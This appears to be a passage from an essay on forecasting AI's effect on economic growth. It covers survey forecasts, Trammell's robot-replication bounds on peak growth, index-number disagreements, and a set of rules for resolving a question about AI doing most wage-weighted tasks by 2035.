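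A few respondents raised measurement problems. An economist who forecast 1.5 percent growth for 2025–29 wrote that many uses of ChatGPT add nothing to recorded transactions, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could lower value added. The point about ChatGPT is sound, but the one about diagnoses applies to nominal GDP, not real GDP, unless the deflator misses the fall in price.

Another economist expected measured productivity to be too low at first, because firms that reorganise around AI and retrain their staff are making an investment that the accounts don't count as an asset. Measured growth would later be too high, once that investment began to raise output.

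The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of the people with the highest growth forecasts in the same survey said American GDP might stop being a relevant indicator, but this was a minor theme. Economists mostly attributed their modest forecasts to slow adoption, ageing, political instability, and shortages of energy and chips. Few seem to have expected large gains that GDP would fail to capture.

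### Trammell's range for peak growth

Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, gives a far wider range in an essay of his own. He forecasts the peak growth rate of real GDP, counting only a rate that lasts while output grows at least tenfold.

Trammell starts with a world in which robots can make everything, including more robots. If a robot can build A robots a year and the economy invests a fraction s of its output, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. He bases a lower limit for the physically possible value of A on octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. With s at 20 percent, that gives growth of 5 million percent a year, more than a million times today's rate. If people automate everything, he considers growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's a natural central case.

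Octopus eggs are a weak basis for a forecast, since few become adults and all of them need food. Trammell acknowledges that resources could become scarce but cites work suggesting that robots might multiply about this fast before that happened. His middle 50 percent range, assuming full automation, is correspondingly wide, from 10 times today's growth rate to a trillion times.

That range is wide partly because the physical economy is hard to predict. Companies might adopt robots slowly, and governments might coordinate to restrain them for two or three decades. Even 25 years of 30 percent annual growth would multiply output about 700-fold, and Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would divide their spending between more of the same goods and new kinds of goods. Measured growth weights goods by their share of spending, so it is uncertain too.

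He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply holds GDP growth to no more than ten times today's rate. It could be a raw material, but it could also be natural beaches, historical artifacts or human company. Adding the quarter of the other cases in which growth also stays that low gives

1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

His overall median is therefore about ten times today's growth rate, or roughly 30 percent a year for the world. Some of the bottlenecks exist only because people would choose to spend money on them. If a government banned renting beaches, measured growth could take off again, although people would be worse off.

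### Disagreements about AI and about the index

Agreeing on prices and quantities first helps show why growth forecasts differ. In the two-work economy, people who accept every number in the original table can still report growth of 9, 82 or 450 percent, depending on the index they use, and more evidence about AI would not settle the difference. If they use the same index and still forecast different growth, they must expect different prices or quantities, which means they disagree about AI, how fast people adopt it, or what buyers want.

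Acemoglu disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about how capable AI will be and when. Acemoglu gets 0.66 percent by assuming modest savings on a twentieth of the economy over ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent a year requires AI that can replace people broadly, and they allow until 2100. Trammell is closer to Erdil and Besiroglu on what machines might eventually do, but he is also unsure what GDP would show if machines brought many new products as well.

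Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and split the variance of their growth forecasts for 2025–29 into three parts. Individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 84 percent, differences between economists considering the same scenario for 16.1 percent, and differences over which scenario was likely for 0.3 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about whether it will arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters disagree about the AI rather than the economics.

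The 0.3 percent is small partly because respondents expected AI to make little difference to growth. The median economist expected growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise expected growth by about 0.1 points. If respondents had expected 30 percent growth under rapid progress, the same disagreement about probabilities would have mattered far more.

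The scenarios also specify AI's abilities only for 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario. Another respondent could treat the rapid scenario as a starting point and expect much more progress after it. The gap between 3.5 and 5.3 percent in the late 2040s may therefore still reflect disagreement about AI. It may also reflect different guesses about how official statisticians will treat AI services by then, since nobody asked respondents to separate the two.

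Karger and colleagues could have asked a second question that gave everyone the same future prices and quantities and asked what growth rate BEA would publish. Any remaining differences between the answers would be about the index.

### Rewriting a vague question

Two people could bet on opposite sides of the question "Will AI do most economically valuable work by 2035?", agree on everything that happened and both claim to have won. A resolvable version is "On 31 December 2035, will AI systems be able to do tasks that accounted for more than half of American wages in May 2026?" It needs the following rules.

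| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Numerator | May 2026 wages for tasks that a commercially available AI system or robot can complete without human help |
| Cost limit | No more than the May 2026 labour cost, adjusted for consumer prices and including failed attempts and checking |
| Weights | Each occupation's total wages in May 2026, divided among its tasks by the hours workers spend on them |
| New tasks | Left out; tasks that disappear after 2026 keep their weight |
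| Quality | At least as good as a typical professional's work in 2026, with no extra credit for better work |
| Data sources | Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data for May 2026, the last O*NET task list of 2026, and a survey of workers' hours that ends before forecasting begins |
| Resolution | Evaluators test 1,000 tasks, drawn at random in proportion to their weights; the answer is yes if more than half pass |

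The rules measure base-year coverage, so a later fall in the price of AI's work or a shift in what people buy cannot change the answer from yes to no.

Tasks with higher total wages are more likely to be drawn, so the share of tested tasks that pass directly estimates the share of wages paid for tasks that would pass. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Using three judges per task would take at least 3,000 hours in total if each comparison took as long as in GDPval. For desk work, the organisers should collect professionals' work in 2026 and store it, so that the standard doesn't change over time. For a task such as lifting a patient out of bed, judges would have to watch the robot do it.

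The wage data leave out the self-employed, so the question covers only employees. It also concerns what AI can do rather than what people use it for. A forecaster interested in use would have to replace "can complete" with "completes" and collect records of who or what did the work in 2035.
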